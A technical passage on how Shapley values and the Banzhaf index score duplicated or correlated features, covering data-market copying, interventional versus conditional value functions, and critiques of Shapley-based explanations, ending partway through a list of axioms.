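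The 2-efficiency rule covers one merger at a time. With three copies of a feature, each has a Banzhaf index of 1/4. Merging two of them gives a feature with an index of 1/2, the sum of their indices, as the rule requires. The third copy's index also rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because it now duplicates one other feature instead of two. Merging the remaining two features gives an index of 1, which is the sum of their new indices but not of the original three. The raw Banzhaf total therefore stays at 1 when one feature becomes two copies, but falls to 3/4 when it becomes three.

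### How the total changes as copies multiply

Han and colleagues worked out the general pattern for exact copies in submodular games, where a feature never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. They call a score replication robust if the total score of a feature's copies is never higher than the feature's score before it was copied.

The curve $g_i(t)$, the expected contribution of feature $i$ when each other feature is present with probability $t$, gives a short derivation of their formulas. Replace $i$ with $k+1$ identical copies. Each copy makes a difference only if the other $k$ are absent, which has probability $(1-t)^k$, so the curves of all the copies add up to $(k+1)(1-t)^k g_i(t)$. The Banzhaf total is the height of this sum at $t = 1/2$ and the Shapley total is the area under it:

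$$\text{Banzhaf total} = \frac{k+1}{2^k}\,\beta_i, \qquad \text{Shapley total} = \int_0^1 (k+1)(1-t)^k\, g_i(t)\,dt.$$

The factor $(k+1)/2^k$ is 1 with zero or one extra copy and 3/4 with two, then falls rapidly toward zero. Leave-one-out importance, the value at $t = 1$, drops to zero with the first extra copy.

If the copies arrive at independent, uniformly random times between 0 and 1, the factor $(k+1)(1-t)^k$ in the Shapley formula is the probability density of the earliest arrival time. The Shapley total is therefore the average amount the feature adds when its first copy arrives. With more copies, the first tends to arrive earlier, when fewer other features are present, and under diminishing returns it then adds more. As the number of copies grows, the total rises towards $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the amount the feature adds on its own.

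Han and colleagues prove the increase for a single extra copy by pairing coalitions. The change in the Shapley total is a weighted sum of $i$'s original contributions. The weights are positive for coalitions that hold fewer than half of the other features, and equal in size but negative for coalitions of the complementary size. They pair each small coalition with a larger one that contains it. Feature $i$ adds at least as much to the smaller coalition, so no pair can lower the total.

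Their worked example has three players, $i$, $p$ and $q$. Player $i$ adds 3 to the empty coalition, 2 to $p$ or $q$ alone and 1 to both together. Its Shapley value is the average over coalition sizes, $(3+2+1)/3 = 2$, and its Banzhaf index is $(3+2+2+1)/4 = 2$. Adding one copy of $i$ changes the Shapley weights on the three sizes from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the two copies together receive 7/3. The Banzhaf weights stay at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the two copies together still receive 2. With $g_i(t) = 3 - 2t$, the formulas above give the totals for more copies.

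| Copies of $i$, including the original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley total | 2 | 2.33 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.82 |
| Banzhaf total | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Leave-one-out total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley result depends on diminishing returns, but the Banzhaf result does not. In a glove market with one left glove, where a right glove is worthless without it, the right gloves' total Shapley value is 1/2 with one right glove, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three. Copying lowers the total because, with more right gloves, the first of them is more likely to arrive before the left glove and add nothing. The Shapley value therefore rewards duplication, as it is commonly said to do, only for features that are useful without much help from others.

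Few real features are exact copies. Han and colleagues also consider altered copies, each of which adds as much as the original to a coalition with no other copy, and at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ to a coalition that already has one. The group's total is then at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ higher than with exact copies. This bound is small for a handful of near-duplicates, but with fifty it is $50\varepsilon$, which may be too large to be useful.

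### Copied sites and copied data

Han and colleagues illustrated the formulas with ten possible facility sites and ten customers. Each customer's benefit from each site was a random whole number between 0 and 20. They then gave one site up to fifty extra copies. Its Shapley total rose with every copy, by smaller and smaller steps, towards the value of the site alone. Its Banzhaf total did not change with the first extra copy, then fell to zero as more were added. These results were all but guaranteed because the game satisfies both assumptions exactly.

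Their simulated data markets are a better test, because a neural network's accuracy is not guaranteed to have diminishing returns. The players were sellers of training data, and a coalition's value was the accuracy of a model trained on its pooled data. One seller re-entered the same data under more and more identities. One task was predicting forest cover from terrain measurements, with five honest sellers holding 1,000 examples each. The others were classifying images from CIFAR-100, with four honest sellers, and from Tiny ImageNet, with three honest sellers holding 2,000 images each. For CIFAR-100, the researchers also varied how the image classes were spread across sellers.

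Both assumptions held approximately. Average contributions shrank as coalitions grew, and copies added almost nothing to coalitions with more members than there were honest sellers. In every setting, the copying seller's share of all credit rose under the Shapley value, while the Banzhaf index was robust. Leave-one-out importance was erratic because it compares only two noisy training runs.

In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) split a synthetic classification task among eight data providers with 60 examples each, and let one of them submit duplicates under extra identities. Over 50 runs, the duplicates multiplied that provider's Shapley total by 1.74 on average and its raw Banzhaf total by 0.70. Slightly altered duplicates gave the same two figures. The leave-one-out multiple was 0.35, but with a standard error of 0.46 it is too imprecise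 to tell us much.

At first sight 0.70 conflicts with the rule that one extra copy leaves the Banzhaf total alone. But a baseline that paid every identity equally multiplied the provider's income by 2.39, about what someone would get by going from one identity in eight to three in ten. For three full copies the formula gives 0.75. (The match is loose, because the amount of data only about doubled, and duplicated examples can change what a model learns.)

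The Shapley value is the score most exposed to duplication, but the size of the gain also depends heavily on the data. In a similar test with four providers, near-duplicates multiplied the Shapley total by 1.72 for news articles but by only 1.07 for CIFAR-10 images.

The gain does not require redundancy either. Burnat and Davidson describe two providers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one provider splits its data into two parts that are both required, the game has three required players and the splitter's Shapley total rises to 2/3. With $k$ parts, its Shapley total is $k/(k+1)$ and its raw Banzhaf total is $k/2^k$. Here and in the duplication case, the splitter's Shapley total grows because it owns more of the players.

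Burnat and Davidson warn that normalising the Banzhaf index can turn a loss from splitting into a gain. In their example, when one of two providers splits its contribution into three required parts, its raw total falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The other provider's index falls further, from 1/2 to 1/8, so the splitter's normalised share rises from 1/2 to 3/4, exactly its Shapley total. Copying has the same effect. If two sellers hold identical data and one enters it three times, each of the four copies has a raw index of 1/8, so the copying seller again has a raw total of 3/8 and a share of 3/4. Only the raw index, then, reliably resists copying. Han and colleagues plotted shares of total credit, and their Banzhaf curves did not rise, but that depended on how far the sellers' data overlapped.

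The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are both symmetric, so each gives an original and its exact copy equal credit. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) describes a market with a raw-data group of three units and two later groups that duplicate it. Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to training data, gave credit to the duplicates and so reduced the raw-data group's share. Replacing it with the Banzhaf index would not help the original contributor, because that index also doesn't depend on which data came first.

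### A ranking that reverses

Copies can also change which feature looks most important. Suppose any one of five copies is enough to add 1 unit of accuracy, extra copies add nothing, and a sixth, unique feature adds 0.1 to every coalition it joins. Removing all five copies lowers the model's accuracy by 1 unit, ten times as much as removing the unique feature.

| Feature | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
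|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five copies | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| The unique feature | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All five copies, summed | 1 | 0.3125 | 0 |

The unique feature ranks last on the Shapley value and first on the Banzhaf index. More generally, if $m$ copies jointly supply $w$ and the unique feature adds $u$, the rankings disagree whenever $w/2^{m-1} < u < w/m$. With two copies, there is no such $u$. With three copies and $w = 1$, $u$ must be between 0.25 and 0.33, so a reversal would be unlikely. With ten copies, the rankings disagree for any $u$ between 0.002 and 0.1.

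Which ranking is better depends on its use. For discarding up to four features, the Banzhaf ranking is better, because it removes only redundant copies and loses nothing, while the Shapley ranking removes the unique feature first and loses 0.1. For discarding five, the Banzhaf ranking is much worse, because it removes all five copies and keeps only 0.1 out of 1.1, while the Shapley ranking keeps one copy and 1.0. Recomputing the scores after each removal prevents this loss, since the last remaining copy then has a Banzhaf index of 1. Recomputing doesn't help someone who reads the Banzhaf ranking without removing any features, and they would mistake the unique feature for the model's main input.

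### What copies do to other features

The unique feature kept its score of 0.1 because it did not interact with the copies. When features overlap, copying one of them changes the scores of the rest. Seiler, Mase and Owen (2022), in *What makes you unique?*, work this out for a Shapley value that measures how much each variable in a data set, such as age or postcode, helps to identify a person. Averaged over everyone in the data, the value of a set of variables is its entropy, the information it provides in bits. Write $H(2)$ for what variable 2 reveals by itself and $H(2 \mid 1)$ for what it still reveals to someone who already has variable 1. With only these two variables,

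$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12 H(2) + \tfrac12 H(2 \mid 1).$$

If a third column duplicates variable 1, this becomes

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13 H(2) + \tfrac23 H(2 \mid 1),$$

because variable 2 now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. The copied variable's own score changes from $\tfrac12 H(1) + \tfrac12 H(1 \mid 2)$ to $\tfrac13 H(1) + \tfrac16 H(1 \mid 2)$.

Suppose each of two variables provides one bit by itself and adds half a bit once the other is available. Each then has a Shapley value of 0.75 bits. If variable 1 is copied, each of its two copies gets 0.417 bits, or 0.833 together, and variable 2 drops to 0.667. The total is still 1.5 bits, so variable 2 loses exactly as much as the copies gain over the original variable 1.

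Copying variable 1 also lowers variable 2's Banzhaf score, from 0.75 to 0.625, a larger drop than under the Shapley value. The two copies of variable 1 have 0.375 each, so their total stays at 0.75, as 2-efficiency requires. With $m$ copies, the weight on $H(2)$ is the chance that all of them are absent when variable 2 is added, which is $1/(m+1)$ for the Shapley value and $1/2^m$ for the Banzhaf index. As $m$ grows, both scores for variable 2 tend to $H(2 \mid 1)$, but the Banzhaf score does so much faster. Replication robustness concerns only the credit that goes to the owner of the copies, so it does not protect the scores of other variables.

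A single column can similarly lower the measured importance of every other variable in a data set. Seiler and colleagues consider a database key, such as a row number, that identifies every person and leaves nothing for any other variable to add. Under the Shapley value, another variable then gets credit only in orders where it comes before the key. With ten ordinary variables, the weight on what a variable reveals alone falls to 10/11 of its value without the key, and the weight on what it adds to the other nine falls to 1/11. The Banzhaf index of every ordinary variable halves, because the key is absent from half of all coalitions.

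Features that work together with the copied one gain credit as copies are added. In the glove market with one left glove and $m$ right gloves, the left glove's Shapley value is $m/(m+1)$ and its Banzhaf index is $1 - 1/2^m$, the chance that at least one right glove is present. Both equal 1/2 when $m = 1$ and approach 1 as $m$ grows. Some of the credit that a group of copies loses can therefore go to the feature that needs them.

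### Scores made entirely of substitutes

In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) explain a prediction by identifying the features that keep it from changing. They list the minimal sets of features whose values, if altered together, can change the prediction. Each set's weight $w$ is the number of altered inputs that do so, called adversarial examples. Holding any one member of the set at its original value blocks all of them. The indices differ only in the fraction of $w$ they give each member of a set of $k$ features, which is $1/k$ for the Shapley value and $1/2^{k-1}$ for the Banzhaf index.

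Each set is therefore a game in which including any one member yields the full value $w$, and the value function is the average of these games. Both indices are linear, so a feature's score is the average of its scores in the individual games. Before averaging, a set of size $k$ gives each of its members $w/k$ under the Shapley value and $w/2^{k-1}$ under the Banzhaf index. Both scores, which Huang and colleagues call AxFi, are positive for every feature that belongs to at least one set and zero for all others.

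Their example has three features and three sets: features 1 and 2 with weight 1, features 1 and 3 with weight 4, and features 2 and 3 with weight 2. Feature 1 scores $\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac42\right) = \tfrac56$, feature 2 scores 1/2 and feature 3 scores 1. The two indices agree because no set has more than two members. With larger sets, they can rank features in opposite orders. Ignoring the common divisor, a feature whose only set is a pair of weight 1 scores 0.5 on both indices, while a feature whose only set has six members and weight 6 scores 1 on the Shapley value and 0.19 on the Banzhaf index.

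Reversals among the leading features were uncommon. Huang and colleagues compared the two rankings for 50 predictions on each of ten data sets, using models that ranged from single decision trees to boosted trees and logistic regression. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which concentrated on the top five features and could reach at most 0.97 with their settings. The average was at least 0.95 on nine data sets. On the tenth, Vehicle, it was 0.83, and one prediction scored 0.09. Vehicle also had very many of these minimal sets. A plausible reason for the general agreement is that sets of one or two features dominate in simple models, and the indices are identical for those sets. The overlap figures alone cannot confirm this.

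The choice of value function, which defines what a coalition is worth, made far more difference than the choice of index. Huang and colleagues also ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP scores, which are Shapley values computed from the model's average prediction when only some inputs are fixed. The average overlap between this ranking and their own Shapley-based ranking, which uses a different value function, was between 0.11 and 0.64, depending on the data set.

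### Padding, or a group that disappears

When scores determine payments, a falling Banzhaf total seems desirable because a data seller should not earn more by opening extra accounts. Under the raw Banzhaf index, a seller who opens nine extra accounts for the same data earns about 2% of the original amount. Under the Shapley value, the seller's earnings rise in any market with diminishing returns, unless they already equal what the data are worth alone.

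That argument assumes that someone is cheating. As Burnat and Davidson point out, a submitted data set looks the same whether one provider controls two accounts or two independent providers hold identical data. If ten hospitals each collected the same records honestly, their Banzhaf values would total 0.02, even though the entire model depends on their data. That is the same penalty a cheating provider with ten accounts would receive.

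Han and colleagues suggest that their criterion applies to feature importance too, even though features can't act strategically. Two redundant features should then together score no more than one of them would alone. A measure can meet this limit by scoring features too low. Leave-one-out importance, for example, meets it but gives zero to every copy of an indispensable input. For interpretation, one would want a total that stays the same however many columns carry the information. Neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf index provides that, though some scores designed for redundant features do.

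Neither index always keeps the copies' total score equal to the feature's original score. When a feature appears twice, the raw Banzhaf total equals the original score, but the Shapley total is higher if diminishing returns are strict. The Banzhaf total falls to 31% of the original score when the feature appears five times and to 2% when it appears ten times, whatever the feature does. Under diminishing returns, the Shapley total stays between the feature's original score and what the feature achieves alone. So if the data contain many versions of temperature, Shapley values give a much less misleading answer about whether a model relies on it. This holds only if the values for all the versions are added up, because the individual scores shrink under both indices.

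Another option is to treat the copies as one feature from the start. In the ranking example, the merged feature scores 1 on the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and leave-one-out importance, and the unique feature still scores 0.1. *Dimensions of Power* recommends care with this approach because each grouping defines a new game, and scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. A high group score can also come from several members that each matter individually or from members that matter only together. The approach works well for exact copies, which clearly belong in one group. When measurements are correlated but each carries some extra information, the analyst has to decide how to group them, and the scores depend on that choice.

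## What it means to remove a feature that is correlated with others

So far the value function has been given, and the only choice was how to average it. That is reasonable for an alarm, because someone can unplug a sensor and see what happens. But a model that expects both a Celsius and a Fahrenheit column cannot run with one of them missing, so the analyst has to substitute other values for the removed column. The choice of substitute determines whether the two columns behave as copies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. For redundant features, the value function often matters more than the choice between the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index.

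### Three ways to take an input away

Let $f$ be a trained model, $x$ the input whose prediction needs explaining, and $X$ a random record from the data. A coalition $S$ is now the set of inputs whose values are known, and $\bar S$ is the rest. The interventional value function keeps the known values and draws the others without regard to them:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

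The conditional value function fills the gap with values that are plausible given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The third option is to retrain. The analyst fits a new model to the features in $S$ alone and takes its accuracy as $v(S)$.

Suppose a patient's record lists the same temperature as 38.5 °C and 101.3 °F, and the analyst wants to remove the Fahrenheit column. Under intervention, the analyst replaces 101.3 °F with another patient's reading, perhaps 97 °F, so the model receives two contradictory temperatures. Under conditioning, the value remains 101.3 °F because the Celsius value implies it. Under retraining, the analyst deletes the column and fits a new model. The interventional score therefore measures how this particular model uses the column, the conditional score measures what information the column gives about the prediction,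 and the retraining score measures what a new model could learn from the column.

Conditioning and retraining give the same result when the model is ideal. If $f$ is the best possible predictor of an outcome $Y$, so that $f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, then averaging it over the unknown inputs, given the known ones, yields $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$, the best possible predictor from $S$ alone. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that three ways of measuring leave-one-out importance under squared error estimate the same quantity: retraining without the feature, averaging it out conditionally, and replacing it with a random draw from its conditional distribution (then halving the rise in error). They conclude that sorting methods by procedure is misleading. In practice the fitted model is never ideal,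 so the estimates can still differ.

A published "SHAP value" for a correlated feature can be either conditional or interventional. SHAP, the most widely used package for Shapley-based explanations, started from a paper that defined the conditional value function. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, draws the missing inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. KernelSHAP therefore computes interventional scores.

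### One copy, three models

The simplest case has a yes/no input $x_1$, equal to 1 in half the records, and an exact copy $x_2$. One model returns $x_1$, a second returns the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a third returns the larger of the two. All three give the same output on every record that can occur, because the inputs are always equal. The scores below are for the record in which both inputs are 1. The Shapley value and Banzhaf index are equal here, as they always are with two features.

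| Model and value function | $v$ with neither, 1 only, 2 only, both | Shapley and Banzhaf (1, 2) | Leave-one-out (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$, interventional | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Average, interventional | 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Maximum, absent inputs set to 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Any of the three, conditional | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

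*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers the model $f = x_1$, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. Removing features by intervention gives $x_2$ no credit, because changing $x_2$ never changes the output. Removing them by conditioning gives $x_2$ half of the total effect, because learning $x_2$ is as informative as learning $x_1$. This credit doesn't violate the null-player axiom, which applies to the value function, since $x_2$ contributes to the conditional value function even though $f$ doesn't depend on it.

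Under intervention, the two copies in the averaging model are not redundant. Each input adds 0.25 whether or not the other is present, so the game is additive and every semivalue, including Shapley and Banzhaf, gives the same scores. The same is true of any linear model. Its interventional score for feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, however strongly the inputs are correlated.

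When absent inputs are set to 0, the maximum behaves like the smoke alarm, where any one input suffices. But this depends on the baseline and on the record. Suppose both inputs are 0 in the record and absent inputs are drawn from the data. With neither input fixed, the average output is 0.5. Fixing one input at 0 leaves the average at 0.5, because the other input then determines the maximum. Fixing both lowers it to 0. The two copies are therefore complements, since neither changes the average without the other, and each has a leave-one-out score of −0.5. Under conditioning, they are substitutes in both records.

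With ten identical copies of a feature, the two indices can differ widely when scores are expressed as fractions of the whole effect. Under intervention, a copy that the model does not use scores 0 on both indices, and each copy in the averaging model scores 0.1 on both. Under conditioning, every copy has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf index of 0.002, whichever model the analyst is explaining. Retraining gives the same figures as conditioning if one column is enough to reach full accuracy. For the averaging model, switching from intervention to conditioning therefore does not change the Shapley value but divides the Banzhaf index by about 50. For the model that uses one column, the same switch raises an unused copy's Shapley value from 0 to 0.1.

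When features are only partly correlated, the results are intermediate. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with all means at 0 and all three inputs equal to 1. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, knowing $x_2$ alone adds $2 + 3\rho$ to the expected output, and knowing it after $x_3$ adds $2 - 2\rho$. The conditional score of $x_2$ is the average of the two, $2 + \rho/2$, and the score of $x_3$ is $3 - \rho/2$. The Shapley value and Banzhaf index both give these scores, because $x_1$ always adds 1, which leaves a game between two features. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores are 2.45 and 2.55, while the leave-one-out scores drop to 0.2 and 0.3. The interventional scores stay at 2 and 3.

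### Does a duplicate get a near-zero Shapley value?

Kumar and Singh (2026), in *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)*, propose a way for companies to decide which data sets to buy. They state that a feature that duplicates information the company already holds gets a near-zero Shapley value when added to the model. Given the examples above, this is true if the fitted model ignores the duplicate and the scores are interventional. In that case, the Banzhaf index is also zero.

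Whether a model ignores a duplicate depends on how it was fitted. Suppose a linear model has two identical temperature columns, with coefficients $a$ and $b$, and every pair with $a + b = c$ fits equally well. A ridge penalty, which adds $a^2 + b^2$ to the error, selects $a = b = c/2$, so the duplicate gets the same Shapley value as the original. A lasso penalty, which adds $|a| + |b|$, is the same for every split in which neither coefficient has the opposite sign to $c$. The fitting algorithm may then put the whole coefficient on one column, and its choice of column can be arbitrary.

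The model that Kumar and Singh use in their main test is logistic regression, which common software fits with a ridge penalty by default. Their Data Value Score takes the average size of the new features' Shapley values and divides it by the largest such value in the model. Imagine a data set that consists of one exact copy of the model's dominant feature. With a ridge penalty the copy and the original tie, and if half of the original effect still exceeds everything else, the data set scores 1, the maximum. The score was supposed to approach 0. (The fully redundant data set in their test doesn't settle the matter, since its five features are themselves part of the base set. The combined set, as they define it, has no duplicate columns.)

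The error has little effect on their recommendations because the Data Value Score serves only as a diagnostic. Their final score relies on a separate redundancy penalty and on the gain in accuracy from adding the new data to the model. That gain is a leave-one-out score, which does fall to zero for a duplicate.

There is some evidence that fitted models tend to ignore features that carry no information beyond the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that training filters such features out, and report supporting experiments with gradient boosting, random forests and neural networks. This helps with a feature that merely correlates with the true cause, but not with an exact copy, because nothing in the data distinguishes the copy from the original. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated features beforehand.

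A feature that is only correlated with an important one still gets a nonzero conditional score. In one simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the outcome depends on the first of two inputs, and the second has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The second input alone explains $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the variance and adds nothing to the first, so its conditional score is the average of the two, 18%, on either index. Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard this as a false discovery. They propose that a feature should score zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. An exact copy of an important input would then score zero too, which is a familiar weakness of leave-one-out importance.

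### Inputs that could not occur

The three models in the table differ only on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0). The differences between their interventional scores therefore come entirely from those inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault.

Janzing and colleagues defend intervention on causal grounds. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a patient's temperature, from the number entered into the program. The numbers cause the output, regardless of how the patient's symptoms affect one another, so no causal model of the patient is needed. Setting one number by hand while the rest keep their usual distribution is an intervention in the sense of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and its expected result is $v_{\text{int}}$. On this view, using the conditional score to credit an unused input confuses association with causation, and trying to improve SHAP by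 estimating conditional distributions more accurately makes it worse.

Their numerical evidence is weaker than this argument. They drew four features at random from smartphone motion data with 10,299 records, predicted one from the other three with a linear model, and repeated this 1,000 times. They took $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ as the true attribution, and interventional scores came closer to it than conditional ones. But for a linear model, that expression is the interventional score by definition.

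Kumar and colleagues object that predictions for impossible records are extrapolation. In their example, a model has inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and an engineered feature $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Drawing $x_3$ independently almost always breaks the equation, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves where it had no training data. They add that this can be exploited, citing Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

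Extrapolation can make interventional scores very large. Let the model be $100x_1 - 99x_2$, with $x_2$ again a copy of $x_1$. On real records it returns $x_1$, like the other three models. For inputs one unit above the mean, its interventional scores are 100 and −99 on both indices, while its conditional scores are 0.5 each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to interventional scores in risk management because such scores can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. A defender of intervention can answer that the scores are right, because if the first sensor drifts by one unit and the second doesn't, the output jumps by 100, and whoever runs the system should know.

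One problem with conditioning is that it requires an estimate of how the unknown features depend on the known ones for each of the $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features. Another is that the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, and a non-sensitive one that matches it perfectly. An audit that lists both features gives different scores from one that lists only one of them, although the model makes the same predictions. They call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22" and take it as one reason to doubt that Shapley values are suited to measuring feature importance.

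Chen and colleagues reply that neither value function is right in general. Scores can be true to the model or true to the data, and which kind is needed depends on the user. Someone who was refused a loan, for example, wants to know what would change this lender's decision. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each value function. They then reset the features to their means one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly certain in advance, because for a linear model the interventional ranking orders features by how much resetting them changes the result.

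The second example uses real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulates a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. A lasso model tends to select one gene from each correlated group, and it may select the wrong one. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. But interventional scores also recovered more of them when the model was an elastic net than when it was a lasso, because an elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties and so shares the coefficients among correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

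Conditional scores can also be nonzero for a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of features to be scored, but not to the model, its conditional score was clearly above zero and the other features' scores shrank. Such scores are useful for detecting whether a model relies on a proxy for a feature its designers deliberately left out, but misleading for anyone who wants to know what the model computes.

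How to treat redundant features depends largely on whether the copies can disagree. If two physical sensors measure the same quantity, one may fail or drift. The model will then receive records such as (1, 0), so the operator needs to know how it behaves on them. Celsius and Fahrenheit columns that a program calculates from the same reading always agree unless the software has a fault. Scoring these columns separately under intervention mostly measures how the fitting algorithm happened to divide a coefficient between them, and merging them is simpler.

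### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors criticise Shapley values for reasons unrelated to correlation. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang define the value of a coalition as the average prediction over all inputs that agree with the known values, each counted equally. The features are then independent, so intervention and conditioning give the same result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes/no functions of any number of variables, irrelevant features can still get larger scores than relevant ones. As before, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction.

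A decision tree from lecture slides by Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, shows how this happens. Inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and $x_3$ is 0, 1 or 2. If $x_1 = 1$, the tree predicts class 1. If $x_1 = 0$, it predicts class 0, except that when $x_3 = 1$ it predicts class 4 or 7, depending on $x_2$. For the input (1, 1, 2), the tree predicts class 1 because $x_1 = 1$, and it would do so whatever the values of $x_2$ and $x_3$. Yet the Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0, 0.083 and −0.5.

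The zero comes from cancellation. Once $x_1$ is known the average prediction is always 1. Without it the average depends on what else is known:

| Known inputs | none | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction without $x_1$ | 17/12 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What $x_1$ adds | −5/12 | −2/3 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| Shapley weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

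The Shapley-weighted sum is exactly 0. The Banzhaf indices of the three features are −1/48, 1/16 and −25/48 (about −0.02, 0.06 and −0.52), so the only relevant feature still ranks last. Renumbering class 4 as class 3 changes the Banzhaf index of $x_1$ to exactly 0 and its Shapley value to 0.028. The Banzhaf index therefore has the same fault as the Shapley value, but in different trees.

The Banzhaf index can, like the Shapley value, give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, because this already happens with two features, where the two indices are equal. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two sensors is on, and all four combinations of readings are equally likely. When the first sensor is on and the second is off, the first guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. But learning that the second is off lowers the average prediction from 3/4 to 1/2 if the first reading is unknown,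 and changes nothing if it is known. Both indices average these two effects, so each gives the second sensor a score of −1/8.

The average also treats class labels as quantities. Marques-Silva gives a second tree that differs only in using classes 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7. The same single feature guarantees the same prediction for (1, 1, 2), but its Shapley value is now 0.278.

Marques-Silva reports that, across all 65,536 yes/no functions of four variables, 62% have at least one input for which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and 12% have at least one for which a relevant feature scores zero. Each function has 16 inputs, which gives about a million combinations of function and input. At most 10% of these combinations have the ranking fault, and at most 4% have the zero score. Most of the functions are also unlike trained models.

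Part of the disagreement is about what the score should explain. In the first tree, the scores add up to −5/12, the difference between this prediction and the average one, and learning that $x_3 = 2$ lowers the average from 17/12 to 1/2. The score accurately describes how learning feature values changes the average prediction, but it is wrong as an account of what guarantees this prediction, which is how many readers would understand "importance".

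Changing the value function removes the fault from both indices. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the known values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Knowing more never destroys a guarantee, so the game is monotone and marginal contributions can't cancel. If a feature belongs to a minimal guaranteeing set, adding it to the rest of that set raises $v$ from 0 to 1. Conversely, if adding a feature to some coalition creates a guarantee, then any minimal guaranteeing set inside the enlarged coalition must contain that feature. Under each index, the relevant features are therefore exactly those with a positive score. In the tree, $x_1$ scores 1 and the others score 0.

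In a monotone game, redundancy does not reduce a member's Shapley value or Banzhaf index to zero. The slides include a vote that needs a total weight of 25 to pass. Three members have weights of 10, 9 and 7, and six small members have a weight of 1 each. The first two members are essential, and they need either the third member or all six small ones. Although the six can jointly replace the third member, that member has a Shapley value of 0.222 and a Banzhaf index of 0.246. Each small member has a Shapley value of 0.014 and a Banzhaf index of 0.004.

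### A Banzhaf measure for dependent features

In *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2025) adapt the Banzhaf index to dependent features. They start from a measure by Datta and co-authors that needs no artificial inputs. The measure counts, across all records, how often changing one feature while holding the others fixed leads to another record in the data with a different predicted class. If the features are yes/no and every combination occurs exactly once, this count divided by the number of records is the Banzhaf index.

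The new measure requires sorting the features into groups of dependent ones. To score a feature, the analyst keeps only the records in which the features within every other group have the same value (or opposite values, if the dependence is negative), and counts changes among those records. With a complete set of records and positive dependence, the result is the Banzhaf–Owen value, which Owen introduced in 1981. In this value, a coalition includes either all or none of the features in every other group, while members of the feature's own group can be included separately.

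Davila-Pena and colleagues prove that, for a yes/no outcome, five axioms determine the measure up to a constant factor:

- A feature that never changes the outcome scores zero.
- Without groups, relabelling the features or their values makes no difference to the scores.
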